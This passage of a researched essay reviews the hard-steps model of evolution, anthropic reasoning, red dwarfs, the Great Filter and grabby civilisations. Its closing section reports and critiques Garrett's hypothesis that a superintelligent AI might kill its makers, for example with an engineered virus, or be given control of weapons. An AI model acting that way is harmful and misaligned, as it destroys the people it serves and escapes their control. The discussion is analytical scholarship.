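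Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether a shortage of oxygen could explain the late dates, as Mills and colleagues later proposed. They assumed that one step was impossible until oxygen had risen, at 0.8 Ga, and that intelligence was impossible until vertebrates lived on land, at 0.34 Ga. Under these assumptions, both steps happened soon after they became possible, which made short waits much more plausible. They still report that over 60% of the weight stayed on a chance below 10⁻¹². Two steps with a maximum of 10¹⁰ Gyr cannot put that much weight so low, so the threshold is probably six in a million here as well. Hard steps are therefore compatible with late oxygen, but the test gives little reason to believe in them.

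### Whether our existence is evidence

The correction for unfinished sequences treats our existence as uninformative. A rival rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. If the universe contains either 10 civilisations or 10 billion, and both are otherwise equally plausible, then under SIA the second is a billion times more likely.

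SIA reverses the result. It weights each hypothesis by the expected number of planets with observers, which is proportional to the chance that all the steps finish in time. The correction divides the likelihood by that same chance, so the two cancel. This leaves the likelihoods in the middle column of the single-step table, which give very long waits almost no support.

There is a reasonable case for SIA. In ordinary reasoning, evidence supports the hypotheses that make it more likely, and a given person is more likely to exist if there are more people. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues object that SIA would make it almost certain that the universe is enormous or infinite, whatever astronomers observed. It would also favour bizarre theories, such as one in which every planet has a vast number of copies on "other planes", merely because they imply so many observers. These objections are good reasons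 for caution, but they do not refute SIA, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that SIA would undermine their conclusion.

The physicist Daniel Whitmire reaches a similar result without relying on SIA. *Abiogenesis* (Whitmire 2022) argues that Carter was wrong to dismiss life on Earth as evidence, because he mishandled "old evidence", meaning facts known before the hypothesis was tested. If a coin has already landed heads three times, we can still ask how likely that was before the tosses. Likewise, we should ask how likely life was before it began. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire 2025) revises the argument. It assumes that life normally takes either much less time to start than a planet stays habitable, or much more. The probability that life starts is nearly 1 in the first case and less than 0.1 in the second. If the two cases are equally plausible beforehand, the fact that life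 started on Earth raises the probability of the first to above 91%.

The coin is a poor comparison because someone would have been there to see it land tails, but nobody would have been here if life had failed to start. Whitmire's analogy of a person wondering whether their parents used contraception is closer. The person's existence is evidence that the parents did not. But the evidence in the analogy is that one particular person exists, and favouring hypotheses that make a particular observer more likely is very close to SIA. If the evidence is only that observers exist somewhere, a universe with enough planets will produce them even if life rarely starts. The factor of ten also comes from Whitmire's definition of a slow start, not from a measurement.

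Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, applied Whitmire's argument to the Drake equation, which multiplies a series of factors to estimate the number of civilisations sending out detectable signals. If the expected number in the observable universe is m, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᵐ. They required this chance to be at least 5%, since we exist, so m must exceed 0.051. They then removed values below this limit from an earlier range of estimates, which reduced the share with m below 1 from 26% to 2.4%.

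This limit would be sound if the observable universe were all there is. If space extends much further, civilisations could be so rare that most regions the size of the observable universe have none, and we would still find ourselves in a region that has one. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that the use of old evidence in such arguments is disputed.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, come down closer to Carter. They imagine a reasoner called Alice and calculate the probability that someone with exactly her memories exists *and* that she is the one picked at random from all observers. Doubling the number of observers doubles the first probability and halves the second. What remains is the chance that there are any observers at all. If each of N planets has a chance p of producing them, this is

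1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Alice's existence is therefore evidence against values of p far below 1/N, but it barely helps us choose between higher values. For a single slow step, their method gives the same floor of 1/T that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found.

This result depends on the random pick. Otherwise, Alice could start from log-uniform priors and become 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, without looking at any of them. Brewer and colleagues consider that conclusion inappropriate. Their objection, like the case against SIA, rests largely on a judgement about which conclusions are acceptable. The estimate that intelligence is extremely rare therefore depends on a philosophical choice that we cannot settle using the dates.

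### What evidence would change the estimate

Finding that one of the steps had a second, independent origin would change the estimate most. If a step takes β years on average, the chance of at least one more origin in a period of τ years is 1 − e^(−τ/β). This is about τ/β when β is much longer than τ, so each further tenfold increase in the wait makes a second origin ten times less likely. Multicellular life evolved more than 40 times, so it cannot normally take trillions of years. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, explain that a second origin of life would be so informative because our existence guarantees that life began once, but not that it began again on Earth or elsewhere. Life on Mars would count as a second origin only if life had not travelled between the two planets.

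An earlier date has less effect, as the debate over the origin of life shows. In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded from life's early appearance that it probably starts fairly easily. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, found the evidence much weaker and did not rule out that life had begun only once in the universe. Spiegel and Turner later showed that the 2002 calculation contained a hidden prior that favoured high rates.

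Spiegel and Turner compared a very fast origin of life with a very slow one. The evidence favours the fast one by a factor roughly equal to the longest time life could have taken to appear while leaving enough time for intelligence, divided by the time it did take. The factor is 15 if life appeared within 0.2 Gyr and could have taken 3 Gyr, but only 1.1 if it took 0.8 Gyr out of a possible 0.9. Even with the dates more favourable to a fast origin, they found a 12% probability under a log-uniform prior that life starts less than once per billion years on average, and that probability rises if the prior allows lower rates.

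The astronomer David Kipping then estimated the rates for life and intelligence together in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020). In most cases of interest, his minimum odds in favour of a fast origin of life are T/2t, where T is the total time the Earth is habitable and t is the part of that time before the first evidence of life. Fossils from 3.7 billion years ago give odds of between three and four to one, and disputed carbon evidence from 4.1 billion years ago gives about nine to one. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) used a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. This raised the odds to 13 to one, above the usual threshold of ten to one for strong evidence. The odds stay above ten to one even if the Earth's remaining habitable time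 is much shorter or longer than expected.

Kipping warns that the new date may be overturned, and that planets like the early Earth may be rare. His odds also assume that everything between life and intelligence can be treated as a single random step. If four hard steps followed the origin of life, life would have had to start early more often, and the same date would give odds of only between five and six to one. Even if life starts easily, the difficulty of the later steps would remain unknown. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that finding complex cells as early as 3 Ga would not rule out an average wait of more than 1,000 Gyr for such cells to evolve.

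A longer habitable window would lower the floor, n!/Tⁿ. For four steps, extending the future from 1 Gyr to the 1.86 Gyr that Graham and colleagues found for land plants would reduce it by a little under half. A window ten times as long would reduce it by a factor of 10,000, because intelligence would then have appeared remarkably early for a process that needed so much luck.

### The prediction about red dwarfs

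Red dwarfs are small, dim stars that make up about three quarters of all stars, and a typical one lasts about a trillion years. The chance of completing n hard steps grows as Tⁿ, where T is the time a planet stays habitable. If red dwarf planets stayed habitable for a trillion years, the chance would be about 37,000 times higher than on Earth for two steps and more than a billion times higher for four. Almost all observers would then live around red dwarfs. Since we do not, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes these planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life.

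This argument treats us as typical of all observers, including those in the distant future. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so no red dwarf planet is yet a trillion years old. Brewer and colleagues point out that most life around red dwarfs could still be yet to come, depending on how closely its timing resembles that of life around Sun-like stars. They conclude that our position counts against red dwarfs having a large majority of all life, but not against their having about as much as Sun-like stars.

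Kipping reached a stronger conclusion without assuming any hard steps. His *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (2021) put the probability that we orbit a Sun-like star by luck at about one in a hundred. *Solar Hegemony* (Kipping 2025) also took into account how early we live in the history of the stars. It found that these two facts together are about 1,600 times more probable if small stars produce no observers than if we were lucky. In his preferred version, stars below about a third of the Sun's mass produce no observers. He acknowledges that a strong enough prior preference for universes with more observers, as under SIA, could outweigh this evidence.

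In that version, planets can produce observers for only 10 Gyr, perhaps because their geological activity then ends. This limit would shrink red dwarfs' advantage in completing four hard steps from more than a billionfold to about fourteenfold, and the prediction of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would no longer require red dwarf planets to be so hostile. But a short window alone explains the two facts about 33 times less well than excluding small stars does, because it doesn't explain why we orbit a star like the Sun.

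Astronomers can test the prediction by checking whether these planets keep their atmospheres, which flares and radiation from the star may strip away. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope suggest that two planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 may have no atmosphere. The results for a third, which orbits farther out, are still inconclusive.

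## Applying the model to the Great Filter and to artificial intelligence

The dates of past steps cannot show how improbable those steps were, but the apparent emptiness of space may offer separate evidence. If civilisations were common, some should have had time to spread, but astronomers see no sign that any has spread.

### The Great Filter

In 1998, Hanson argued that at least one stage between dead matter and a civilisation that starts colonising the universe must be very unlikely. Life on Earth has tended to fill whatever territory it could reach, and he gave our descendants more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting to colonise the universe within a million years. Yet none of the billion trillion (10²¹) stars in the visible universe seems to have produced a civilisation that did so. Hanson called whatever makes the whole route so unlikely the Great Filter.

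He listed nine stages, from a suitable star system through simple cells, complex cells, sex and tool-using animals to our present state and then colonisation. If the unlikely stages are behind us, we have been lucky. If the last stage is the unlikely one, almost every civilisation at our stage fails to spread, and ours will probably fail too. Failing to spread need not mean extinction, since travel between stars may be too hard. But an explanation based on culture, such as a loss of interest in growth, would have to apply to nearly every civilisation, because one exception could fill a galaxy.

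Each hard step puts part of the filter behind us, but we can't tell from its date how large that part is. Suppose intelligence needs four hard steps within 5.5 Gyr, and each of the 10²¹ stars has one suitable planet. If each step takes 100 Gyr on average, about one planet in 2.6 million succeeds, and some 380 trillion civilisations reach our stage. Something must then stop all of them. If each step takes a million Gyr on average, the chance of even one civilisation anywhere is only about 4%, and no later obstacle is needed. The steps fall on the same average dates in both cases.

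Other parts of the filter don't affect the timing. A planet either forms around the right kind of star or it doesn't, and waiting longer won't help. Hanson thought that nine hard steps averaging about 30 Gyr each would be enough to account for the filter if only 1% of stars were suitable and we had only a 1% chance of avoiding disaster. These waits seem too short. By the formula for hard steps, about one planet in 4 trillion would complete all nine within 5 Gyr, which would still leave thousands of expanding civilisations. The average wait would have to be about 93 Gyr for the expected number to be one. Nobody knows the true waits, so the correction barely weakens his argument.

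The Great Filter argument depends on the hard steps model less than Mills and colleagues suggest. They reject the model and object to the argument for relying on it. But even if no biological step was improbable, we would still need to explain why we see no other civilizations. The remaining candidates are rare planets, unusual geology and some obstacle still ahead of us. Their account of evolution would therefore be a reason to worry more about the future, unless expansion through space is impossible or hard to detect.

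In 2008 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Technology Review* that finding life on Mars would be bad news if that life had arisen independently of life on Earth. Two origins in one solar system would suggest that life starts easily, so the origin of life could not be a large part of the filter. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that the main obstacle is the origin of life, 30% that it is a later step we have already passed, and 20% that it is still to come. The discovery would rule out the first possibility and raise the last to 40%. Fossils of Martian animals would be worse news, because they would rule out most of the later biological steps too.

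Bostrom set a high standard for a future filter. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) recounts his point that Europe's thousand-year recovery from the fall of Rome is a minor delay for a civilisation that might last millions of years. The Mars argument fails if microbes travelled between Mars and Earth. Hanson, who had discussed Martian life in similar terms, added that the two planets might have shared some rare early condition that made it easy for life to arise on both.

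Katja Grace argued in 2010 that we should expect a filter ahead even without such a discovery. An early filter and a late one explain the silence equally well, but many more civilisations reach our stage if the filter is late, and SIA gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers. Someone who started out 99.9% sure that the filter is behind us, but thought a late filter would allow a million times as many civilisations like ours, would end up 99.9% sure that it is ahead after applying SIA.

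Even people who accept SIA can resist this conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that SIA also strongly favours the idea that we live in a computer simulation, because an advanced civilisation could simulate enormous numbers of people. If we do, the empty sky might be part of the simulation, and at least some civilisations must have survived long enough to run one.

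In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) assumes that expanding civilisations, or their self-copying probes, prevent new observers from arising in the regions they occupy. If such expansions start at a rate λ, the share of space still open is e^(−kλ), where k depends on their speed and the time elapsed. He also assumes that observers like us arise in proportion to λ, so their number is proportional to λe^(−kλ). That number is largest when kλ = 1, at which point expansion has filled about 63% of the universe. SIA then favours a universe where many civilisations spread. But the calculation holds fixed the proportion of civilisations that expand. If that proportion can vary, SIA again favours many civilisations at our stage for each one that gets further, as Grace argued.

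### Why humans seem early

Expanding civilisations might also explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows as tⁿ, so long-lived planets should produce most intelligent life, and produce it late. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times longer. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) combines the power law with estimates of when habitable stars form and how long their planets last. With six hard steps, humans are among the earliest 11% of civilisations even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. With three steps, we are among the earliest 10% if the limit is 15 billion years. If some planets last for trillions of years, we are usually among the earliest 1%.

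"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness" attributes humanity's early arrival to a deadline. Suppose that some civilisations, which the paper calls grabby, expand quickly, last indefinitely, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent others from evolving there. As they fill the universe, fewer places remain where a new civilisation could arise. Any civilisation that sees no others in the sky must therefore have arisen before the deadline, however long planets last.

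The model has three inputs. The first is the power n. The spacing rule gives 3.9 hard steps when based on the 1.1 Gyr left in a window of 5.4 Gyr, and 12.5 when based on the 0.4 Gyr that life took to appear. The team chose six as a middle value and considered anything from three to twelve plausible. The second is how often grabby civilisations arise. The team estimated this by treating our date, 13.8 Gyr after the Big Bang, as typical of the dates when such civilisations start.

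The third input is the speed of expansion, which they inferred from the fact that we see no occupied regions. A slowly expanding civilisation would be visible long before it arrived, and its territory would usually look much larger than the full Moon. One that expands at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after its own light does, so few observers see it coming. They concluded that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

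With these inputs, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If grabby civilisations start out as quiet ones, which do not expand, we can expect one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations becomes grabby. For us to expect one there now, the proportion must be below one in 10 million, even if quiet civilisations last a million years. Finding another civilisation in our galaxy would therefore suggest that we are less likely to expand.

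Humans seem early only if there were many hard steps or if planets last a long time, and both are uncertain. The longer future that Graham and colleagues found for land plants would lower the estimate of 3.9 steps to about 2.3. The estimate of 12.5 assumes that life started early by luck, but an easy origin would explain the early start at least as well. If small stars produce no observers, as Kipping proposed in *Solar Hegemony*, most of the time left for later observers also disappears. Hanson and colleagues reply that this works only if small stars are almost entirely excluded, not just less suitable. They doubt that excluding them is reasonable, because life might evolve in settings unlike Earth, such as planets covered by ocean.

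The puzzle also assumes that we are a random draw from all the civilisations that will ever exist. Under SIA, only the number of observers in our own situation matters, so later civilisations do not make our early arrival surprising. Brewer and colleagues do use a random draw, but argue that it should be from individuals, not civilisations. This creates a problem for the grabby model, because a civilisation that fills a million galaxies would presumably contain far more individuals than one planet does. A random individual should therefore expect to live in such a civilisation, unless whatever fills those galaxies does not count as an observer.

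Kipping notes that the criticism of hard steps by Mills and colleagues also weakens the model. His own calculation doesn't assume hard steps. With probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now even if only about one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. Expansion could therefore impose a deadline even if evolution had no hard steps, but our date looked so early because hard steps were assumed.

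Two other objections concern what astronomers should see. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) finds the scenario in tension with the principle that the universe is much the same everywhere, since it puts us in an unusually empty region. This objection is fairly weak, because a universe with both full and empty regions could still be uniform on average. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expanding civilisations are easy to see. If they are not, we can no longer infer how fast they travel from the empty sky. Hanson and colleagues accept this, and suggest that astronomers could look for faint circular borders around occupied regions.

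### The genetic code and language

These calculations don't identify which steps form the filter. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that the two most important are the origin of the genetic code and the origin of symbolic language. Carter suggested nearly the same pair in 1983, but neither is listed separately in Hanson's nine stages or the five popular candidates.

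Both steps involve a circular problem. A genetic code is useless without molecules to translate it, but cells build those molecules from instructions written in the code. Words are useless until a group shares rules for interpreting them. If C is the code and I is the machinery that interprets it, the code must specify the machinery, I = f(C), and the machinery must sustain an organism that preserves the code, C = g(I). A stable code must satisfy both conditions, so C = g(f(C)). This means neither the code nor the machinery can finish evolving before the other starts.

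The team use game theory to describe how a population might reach the crossing point. Molecules or individuals benefit from sharing a convention, but they can also benefit from exploiting others' efforts. The crossing point may resemble a mountain pass approached along a narrow ridge, where copying errors, misreadings or cheating can push a population off either side before it reaches the pass.

This gives a reason why particular steps might be hard, which lists of candidate steps often lack. But a precarious crossing may not be rare, since many populations may have attempted it over millions of years, and the shape of the path does not determine how long a planet would normally wait for a success. The team present the link to the Great Filter as a conjecture, which would mean, if right, that much of the filter is behind us.

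### Whether intelligence is hard to build

If language was so hard to evolve, it might also be hard to engineer. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had argued, however, that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did, just as birds showed that machines heavier than air might fly. Shulman and Bostrom asked how far Carter's selection effect undermines this argument.

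They compared two possibilities. In one, brains can improve smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life evolve intelligence at that level. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. Because of the selection effect, our existence alone does not show which is true.

Luck matters most to anyone who hopes to create intelligence by rerunning evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶, and they calculated that another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting only for intelligence, but nobody could say by how much. If evolving intelligence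 also took extraordinary luck, engineers would have to simulate a vast number of planets instead of one.

How much luck is plausible depends partly on which anthropic rule we use. The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours easy intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in this comparison, which would overwhelm almost any biological evidence. Our late arrival weakens this result a little because it favours intelligence that evolves fairly reliably but takes billions of years. Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were randomly chosen from some group of actual observers. This gives no such automatic boost to easy intelligence, so evidence from the history of life matters more.

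Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability, is a relevant part of that history. Like a second origin of life, these repeats are informative because our existence does not guarantee them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved impressive abilities separately. These cases are evidence against the idea that it takes extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal.

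The separate evolution of intelligence in animals such as octopuses does not show that every step towards human intelligence was likely. The wormlike ancestor these animals share with humans may already have had some very improbable feature that all of them inherited, just as animals with very different eyes inherited some of the same proteins and genes. An octopus brain may also work in a way that evolution could not have extended to human intelligence. No other living species has reached our level, though humans may have prevented that.

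The spacing of hard steps also limits how much luck could have been involved. With seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years of habitability left, only 21% of successful planets would produce intelligence as early as Earth did. With hundreds of hard steps, intelligence arising this early would be almost impossible. Hard steps are also unlikely to be crowded into recent history. If there were five and humans completed the last, the chance that any of the other four fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.5%.

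This evidence limits the number of lucky steps but not the amount of luck in any one of them. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a kind of luck that the timing of evolutionary steps would not reveal. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that can never support human intelligence and that prevents a better one from evolving. They conclude that, under the self-sampling assumption, the evidence gives perhaps moderate support to the view that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

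The difficulty of evolving intelligence is a poor guide to the difficulty of engineering it. Even if the first cell was a very unlikely accident, engineers can use electricity and never need to build a cell. Evolution also had no goal of producing intelligence, and often selected against it when large brains used too much energy or took too long to mature. Engineers can choose the goal, abandon a bad design and study a brain that already works.

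By late 2026, AI systems can take part in the kind of open-ended intellectual work that the 2012 argument could only forecast. For example, Brewer and colleagues used Google's Gemini Pro to discuss the ideas in their October 2026 paper on anthropic reasoning. Engineers trained these systems largely on human writing rather than rerunning evolution, so the systems started with the products of a language that had already evolved. This shows that people can build such abilities, but not that they would often evolve without help.

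### Whether AI is the filter

AI is a natural candidate for a filter ahead of us if civilisations that reach our stage usually go on to build it. This suggestion is nearly as old as the term "Great Filter". When a member of a mailing list raised the danger of uncontrolled AI, Hanson (1996) replied that a filter ahead would leave us about one chance in 10²⁰ of starting a wave of colonisation.

Garrett (2024) makes the case in more detail in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. He expects AI to advance much faster than the ability to live on several planets, so a single disaster could end a civilisation. Competing groups might give AI control of weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligent AI might kill its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus. He estimates that a civilisation would send out radio signals for only 100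 to 200 years. On optimistic assumptions about life, roughly one civilisation appears in the galaxy every century, so only one or two would be broadcasting at any time, which would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

An AI that replaced its makers would not explain why nobody has spread through space, because the AI could do so itself. Garrett accepts that machines would be especially well suited to the task. Such an AI would be a catastrophe for its makers but not the Great Filter. A nuclear war that destroyed both the makers and their AI would leave nothing to spread, but to be the Filter it would have to happen to almost every civilisation. If one new civilisation arose in our galaxy every century, there would be about 100 million over 10 billion years. If just one of them had left behind machines that kept copying themselves and travelling, those machines could have crossed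 the galaxy many times by now.

Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests why machines might not spread. He expects birth rates to fall until civilisations die out, leaving machines that never become conscious and stop working once they have no users. But spreading does not require consciousness. Hanson's example is crabgrass, which colonises new ground without intending to. A machine that could gather materials and copy itself might do the same.

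Garrett's argument also depends on intelligent life being common. If the hard steps were improbable enough, there were no other civilisations for AI to destroy, and the silence is no evidence that it would destroy ours. Grace's use of SIA avoids this problem by favouring a filter ahead of us, but it doesn't clearly identify AI as that filter. As Shulman and Bostrom report, she reasoned that AI should be better than its makers at crossing space, so a late filter is evidence against AI powerful enough to do so. A weaker AI that destroys its makers and goes no further could still be the filter.
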